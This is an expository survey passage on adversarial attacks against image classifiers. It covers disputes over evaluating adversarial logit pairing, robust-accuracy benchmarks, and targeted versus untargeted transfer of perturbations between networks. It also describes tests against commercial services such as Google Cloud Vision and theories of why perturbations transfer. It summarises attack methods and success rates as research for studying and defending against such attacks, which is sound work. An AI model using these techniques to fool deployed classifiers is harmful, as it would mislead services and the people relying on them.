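Evaluators can use targeted attacks to find errors of any kind, but testing a network against a few chosen targets can't show that it is robust. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that Kannan and co-authors proposed in 2018, illustrates the difference. It trains a network to classify an image correctly and to give similar logits for that image and a targeted adversarial version of it.

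Kannan and co-authors tested the defence on ImageNet with targeted attacks and an L∞ budget of 16/255. They reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that the defence's developers had released, using the same budget:

| Test | Accuracy | Attacker's success |
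|---|---|---|
| targeted, random classes | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| untargeted | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the targeted test, the remaining 0.8% of images presumably received a third label, neither the right one nor the target.

Most of the fall from 27.9% came from a more thorough search rather than the change of goal. The original evaluation code took 20 PGD steps, and raising that to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. Engstrom and colleagues used up to 1,000. They found that the defence sometimes made the loss bumpier around an image, so gradient descent needed more steps to find adversarial examples that were still there.

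The two sides may not have tested the same network. Kannan and co-authors accepted the result for the released network but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, were somewhat more favourable to the defence, finding that it may provide some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its developers had reported. Two variants from the same developers that need less computation only made adversarial examples harder to find.

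Engstrom and colleagues also object to the original test in principle, because a defence that only prevents attackers from forcing a chosen class is weaker than one that prevents all errors. Kannan and co-authors had justified using targeted attacks by citing Athalye and co-authors, who recommended them for ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the recommendation was about evaluating attacks and doesn't extend to showing that a defence is secure.

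This objection made little difference on the released network, where attacks could force almost every class and targeted and untargeted attacks gave nearly the same result. It matters more for a partly robust network, where an attack may be unable to force most random targets even though it can cause every image to be misclassified.

### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, the public ranking, uses AutoAttack and counts any wrong label as an error, so its figures measure untargeted robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best results as of July 2026. The last column is robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack.

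| Dataset | Norm and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 60% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 79% |

All four networks use MeanSparse, a modification that developers apply after adversarial training. The best CIFAR-10 result is much better than that of the network from Mądry's group, whose accuracy AutoAttack reduces to 44.04%. Most of the difference between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures under L∞ comes from ordinary accuracy, because about the same share of correct answers survives the attack on both. However, the ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget and a quarter of the one in the logit pairing dispute.

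The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so there may be better results since then. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports higher robust accuracy on all three datasets after adding a diffusion model's internal representations to a leading training method. Sources also disagree about which network ranks first on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists one by Bartoldson and co-authors, which has the same architecture as the network Bunzel lists but is possibly the version without MeanSparse. Its evaluation used only part of AutoAttack and a quarter of the test images, which gave scores about half a point higher than RobustBench's. Small differences between papers may therefore come from the test rather than the network.

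A targeted test would make the same networks look more robust. On the best CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack changes the label of 18.3% of all test images from right to wrong. If AutoAttack misses no errors, a perfect attack aimed at a random wrong class would succeed on between 2.0% and 18.3% of the images. The low figure applies if each vulnerable image can be pushed into only one wrong class, and the high figure if each can be pushed into all nine. For the best ImageNet network, the range is 0.02% to 16.7%. That network's accuracy is 78.80% without an attack and 62.12% under untargeted attack, but against random targets it could stay close to 78.80% if each vulnerable image can be pushed into only a few classes.

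## Does a perturbation built on one model carry over to another?

Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates on the victim model's outputs and used them to build perturbations that fooled the victim. Most research on transfer instead uses pretrained networks as surrogates and sends the victim no queries. Perturbations built this way often make the victim output a wrong label, but much less often make it output the label the attacker chose.

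### Two transfer rates

The untargeted transfer rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim model misclassifies, and the targeted transfer rate is the share that it gives the attacker's chosen label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports untargeted transfer as the victim's remaining accuracy, so a lower number means more transfer, and calls the targeted transfer rate the matching rate.

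*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calculates the targeted transfer rate only over examples that already succeed on the surrogate. Suppose 80 of 100 perturbed images get the target label on the surrogate, and 20 of those 80 also get it on the victim. The rate is then 25%, compared with 20% if all 100 images are counted.

Two models can have the same boundary around the source class but assign different classes to inputs outside it. For example, a second model could have the same weights as the four-pixel classifier with classes A, B and C, but with B's constant 0.3 lower and C's 0.3 higher. The table gives the logits for A, B and C in that order.

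| δ | First model | Label | Second model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.10, 1.50, 1.20 | A | 2.10, 1.20, 1.50 | A |
| (−0.16, 0, 0.16, 0) | 1.78, 1.82, 1.52 | B | 1.78, 1.52, 1.82 | C |
| (−0.24, 0.10, 0.24, −0.10) | 1.72, 2.08, 1.38 | B | 1.72, 1.78, 1.68 | B |

The perturbation in the second row is for an attacker who wants B and can see only the first model. In that direction, both models stop classifying the image as A at the same point, a change of 0.15 per pixel. The second model then classifies it as C, so the attack transfers only as an untargeted attack. To get B from both models, the attacker also has to change pixels 2 and 4 and make the largest change to any pixel 50% bigger.

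### From one surrogate to several

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer on 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly. The networks were three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16, and GoogLeNet. For the targeted attacks, they gave each photograph a hand-picked target label far in meaning from the true one.

In the first experiment, each perturbation was built on one network and tested on the other four. In the second, each was built on four networks at once and tested on the fifth. The last column shows the root mean square change per colour value, in brightness levels.

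| Attack | Surrogates | Result on an unseen network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| untargeted | one | 5–39% still classified correctly | 23 |
| untargeted | four | 0–6% still classified correctly | 17 |
| targeted | one | 0–4% given the target label | 23 |
| targeted | four | 11–46% given the target label | 30–31 |

Targeted perturbations built on a single network all made that network predict the target label, but they almost never did so on other networks. Making them larger didn't help, so size alone can't explain why perturbations built on four surrogate networks transferred better.

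Liu and colleagues attacked several networks together by averaging the networks' probabilities for the target and minimising the negative logarithm of that average. This doesn't require every network to classify the image as the target. If three networks give the target a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is still 0.75. Even on the networks used to build them, the targeted perturbations produced the target label only 63% to 99% of the time.

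All these perturbations are large. The usual L∞ budget in later transfer studies, 16/255, limits the root mean square change to 16 levels. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2 levels, the perturbations fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. An image that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the victim's.

They also mapped the labels around one photograph of an anemone fish, in a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The boundaries of the correct label lined up well across the five networks. Farther out, the labels differed from network to network, even among the ResNets, and each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 labels in the plane. The four-pixel example shows the same pattern, though one photograph is weak evidence for it.

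### More steps and a simpler loss

Later researchers concluded from such results that targeted transfer needed methods that take a lot of computation, such as training a separate generator for every target class. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that researchers had mostly stopped the ordinary iterated attack too early, typically after 20 steps or fewer. That is enough for untargeted transfer, but targeted transfer kept improving for hundreds of steps.

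The attacks perturbed 1,000 ImageNet-like images within a budget of 16/255, using momentum, smoothed gradients, and random resizing and padding of the image at each step. The random resizing mattered most, probably because it stops the perturbation from fitting one network too closely. The attacks also replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, which is the negative of the target class's logit. The table gives targeted transfer rates for perturbations built on ResNet-50.

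| Victim | Cross-entropy: 20 steps | 300 steps | Logit loss: 20 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

After 20 steps the two losses perform similarly, so a short test would have missed most of the difference. The choice of surrogate also matters a great deal. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate, no targeted success rate exceeded 13.2%, even with the logit loss and 300 steps.

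Zhao and colleagues explain the advantage by the slope of each loss with respect to the target's logit. The slope of the logit loss is always −1, while that of cross-entropy is the target's probability minus 1, so it shrinks from −0.8 at a probability of 0.2 to −0.01 at 0.99. The surrogate soon gives the target a probability near 1, and the cross-entropy gradient fades even though the victim may not yet classify the image as the target. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) gives a similar account, in which the gap between the target's logit and those of the other classes stops growing as the other classes' probabilities approach zero.

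But the fading can't be the whole explanation. The attack divides each gradient by its size before adding it to the momentum, then steps along the signs of the momentum. A gradient that is 100 times smaller therefore produces the same step, unless some of its entries round to zero.

The direction of the gradient also changes. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.99 and two rivals have 0.009 and 0.001. After rescaling, the cross-entropy step follows

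```
∇Z_t − 0.9 ∇Z_1 − 0.1 ∇Z_2
```

Much of this step lowers the logit of the surrogate's strongest rival class, which may not be the victim's strongest rival. The logit loss only raises the target's logit. This would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that perturbations made with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which also lowers the strongest rival's logit, transferred consistently worse than those made with the logit loss.

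The choice of target also affects which loss transfers better. With the second most probable class as the target, cross-entropy transferred 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. With the least probable class, cross-entropy transferred 25.1% of the time and the logit loss 52.8%, so testing only easy targets would have favored the loss that does worse on hard ones.

Attackers can also improve a finished perturbation. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes it on the surrogate and averages the versions produced along the way. With cross-entropy loss and random targets, this raised the success rate of perturbations built on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%.

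All these rates are averages over many images, and the chance of success can differ widely from image to image. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports an experiment in which the expected targeted transfer rate averaged 0.02 and never exceeded 0.6 for any starting image. A high average rate therefore doesn't assure an attacker of success with one particular photograph.

### The 2026 benchmark

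Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than one hundred transfer attacks and test them under shared settings. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The victims were three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The test used 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

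| Attack | Goal | Surrogate itself | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one sign step | untargeted | 49.2% | 33–55% | 12–19% |
| iterated sign steps | untargeted | 99.6% | 18–37% | 8–16% |
| the same with momentum | untargeted | 99.9% | 37–58% | 15–28% |
| OPS | untargeted | 99.8% | 98.6–98.8% | 90.6–97.1% |
| logit loss | targeted | 57.2% | 17–23% | 2–25% |
| Everywhere | targeted | 99.8% | 45–73% | 23–73% |
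| L2T | targeted | 100% | 79.4–88.6% | 41.5–93.6% |

Iterating the sign step doubles the attack's success on the surrogate but makes the perturbation transfer worse, because the extra steps fit it to details that other networks don't share. Most of the successful attacks counter this by averaging gradients over varied conditions. OPS, the best untargeted attack, randomly perturbs the image and applies many transformations to it. L2T chooses a new combination of transformations at every step.

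L2T had the highest average among the targeted attacks, although its developers designed it as an untargeted one. In Wang and colleagues' table, it matches or beats Everywhere on every victim model, even though they write that attacks designed for a target generally do better and name Everywhere as the best of those that transform the image.

Defences stop targeted transfer much more effectively than untargeted transfer. L2T reached its target on 86.8% of images against a defence that removes noise from the image, but on at most 2.9% against the other four. Untargeted attacks with OPS caused errors on 61% to 98% of images across the five defences. The 61% figure, for an adversarially trained network, overstates the attack's effect. Even the weakest attacks caused errors on about 40% of images there, and most of those errors probably occur without any attack.

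One row of the targeted results is hard to believe. OPS reached its target on 36% to 70% of images against the defended models, but on only 20% to 27% against the ordinary convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that every targeted attack had limited effect on the defences, which doesn't fit this row, and they don't comment on the mismatch.

They mainly criticize earlier work for often comparing new attacks with weak or unrelated ones. Variance tuning, a gradient-based attack, averaged 52.7% over all the models in the untargeted test, while two later attacks of the same kind, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Researchers also compared several image-transforming attacks only with attacks that don't transform the image, which made the new attacks look stronger.

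Other problems affect the measurements. Some studies tested perturbed images with unrounded pixel values, although a real attacker usually has to round them to save an image file. Many of the better attacks compute several gradients per step, so comparing attacks at equal numbers of steps ignores the extra computation. Results also depend on which weights the surrogate uses, because the newer weights for the standard ResNets were trained with stronger methods and are more robust.

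Such details may explain why the logit attack did so much worse in the benchmark than in 2020. Zhao and colleagues measured a 62.7% success rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, compared with 22.8% in the benchmark, with the same budget and number of steps. There, the attack reached its target on only 57.2% of images even on the surrogate, so it often failed before any transfer. The scaled and margin-based losses from *Logit Margin Matters* did no better, averaging 14.5% compared with 14.8% for the logit attack.

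### Commercial systems

Commercial services further complicate transfer because their labels differ from the surrogate's. Liu and colleagues sent their perturbed images to Clarifai, an image classification company. Of the targeted images built on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% received a label close to the target. With four surrogates, the figures rose to 76% and 18%. These rates are approximate because the researchers judged by eye which labels were close.

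Zhao and colleagues tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, using four dissimilar surrogates. Targeted attacks succeeded on 18% of images with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 51% with either loss.

The service returns up to ten labels, each with at least 50% confidence. Zhao and colleagues counted a targeted success if the target appeared anywhere in the list, and an untargeted success if the true label was missing. A list containing both labels would therefore count as a targeted success but an untargeted failure. A targeted success guarantees an untargeted one only when the classifier returns a single label.

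Vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words, have no fixed list of labels. According to Wang and colleagues, attacks transfer between them partly because many learn to represent a picture and its caption in similar ways. Their review describes several such attacks, but their benchmark covers only image classifiers, so its success rates don't show how often a targeted perturbation would work on the commercial vision-language models of 2025 and 2026.

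### Why perturbations transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that perturbations carry over between models because the models' gradients align. If different networks learn similar weights, a perturbation that follows one network's gradient also roughly follows another's. They tested this explanation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues rejected it after finding that, on ImageNet, two networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular for most images.

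This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly perpendicular gradients could overlap enough to explain untargeted transfer. A change of 23 levels per value on a 224 × 224 colour image has an L2 norm of about 35, while the smallest perturbations that fool such networks have a norm of around 0.2. If the victim model were linear, the larger perturbation would need a cosine of only 0.006 with the victim's gradient to succeed, and two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. However, a linear approximation is doubtful over such a distance.

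Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

```
useful:  the average of y × f(x) is above 0
robust:  the average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) within the budget is still above 0
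```

Suppose a feature favours the right class by 0.1 on average, and an attacker can shift it by 0.3. The feature is useful but not robust, because the attacker can make it favour the wrong class by 0.2. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including ones that people can't see.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network classified it as a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. The whole training set looked mislabelled to people. The team then trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary images with the right labels.

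| Training labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| random target for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| fixed target for each source class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every perturbed dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will misclassify real dogs as cats. The network can only have reached 43.7% accuracy by learning from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

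Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on such a set, built with ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from the set were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's perturbations. This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared features, but five designs are too few to rule out other causes, such as a general similarity to ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues also cite perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer, and networks can't learn a good classifier from these. Shared features therefore can't account for every adversarial example.

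The theory also seems to predict more targeted transfer than occurs. If a perturbation contains real features of the target class, another network should also assign the target label, but Liu and colleagues found that this almost never happened with one surrogate. A few such features are probably enough to weaken the source class but not to raise the target class above the other 998. Ozbulak and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since most of their perturbed images received a label that the second network had already ranked among its top five.

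Transfer also depends on how smoothly the networks respond to their input. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) reports that perturbations transfer more often between networks with a lower Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. Smoother networks are each harder to fool, but a group of them is more likely to make the same mistakes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny therefore trains the networks in such a group to respond to different directions in the input.

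This changes the networks rather than the perturbation, so transfer depends on more than the attack. Shared features could still help explain transfer, because smoothing a network may also change which features it learns.

### Drawing the target class

Zhao and colleagues argue that fragile features aren't enough for targeted transfer and that the perturbation has to contain features people would recognise. When they started from random noise and removed the budget, the perturbations began to resemble the target class. Of these images, 84.1% transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) blurs this contrast by arguing that networks entangle fragile and robust features, so a pattern that looks meaningless can still be related to a visible one.

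If targeted transfer depended entirely on the perturbation depicting the target class, it should fall sharply when the budget is too small to depict it. Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with TTP, which trains a generator for each target class and whose perturbations depict that class more clearly. The table gives transfer rates to DenseNet-121.

| Attack | Surrogates | Budget 16/255 | Budget 8/255 |
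|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 37.5% |
| logit loss | ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 44.5% |
| TTP | four ResNets | 92.9% | 63.2% |
| logit loss | four ResNets | 99.4% | 92.6% |

Halving the perturbation budget reduced TTP's success rate more than the logit attack's, as predicted. With four surrogates, the logit attack still succeeded 92.6% of the time at the smaller budget, so strong targeted transfer doesn't always need a large perturbation or a clear drawing of the target class. However, this test used only ten target classes and an undefended victim network.

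Perturbations within these budgets still count as small by the usual norms, even if they faintly resemble something. Zhao and colleagues expect the perturbations wouldn't change what people see in the picture, but didn't test this.

Other researchers no longer keep the perturbation within a small budget. Zhang and colleagues, who generated new pictures of the same corgi, write that small perturbations increasingly fail as defences improve, particularly when an attack has to transfer. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) build on that method by adding a second object, the carrier, to the background. The carrier can share some visual traits with the target class, show stronger traits of that class while still being a different object, or be an example of the class. They report that targeted transfer improved at each stage.

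Jiang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the transfer rate. They imagine an ideal classifier that responds only to what a picture really shows. Let γ be its probability for the target minus its highest probability for any other class, and let κ limit the victims' average disagreement with it, measured as a KL divergence. Then, if γ is positive,

```
targeted transfer rate ≥ 1 − 2κ/γ²
```

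If κ is 0.1, the bound is 69% for γ = 0.8 and 20% for γ = 0.5, so it guarantees more transfer for clearer examples of the target. But a positive γ means that the ideal classifier also gives the target label, so the bound applies only to pictures for which that label is arguably right.

The experiment has the same problem when the carrier is a real example of the target class. A picture of a dog beside a teapot contains a teapot, so "teapot" isn't clearly a mistake for a classifier that can output only one label. When the carrier only resembles the target, the label is still wrong, but the gain in transfer is smaller. In either case the attacker has replaced part of the scene, so the result isn't a small perturbation of the original photograph.
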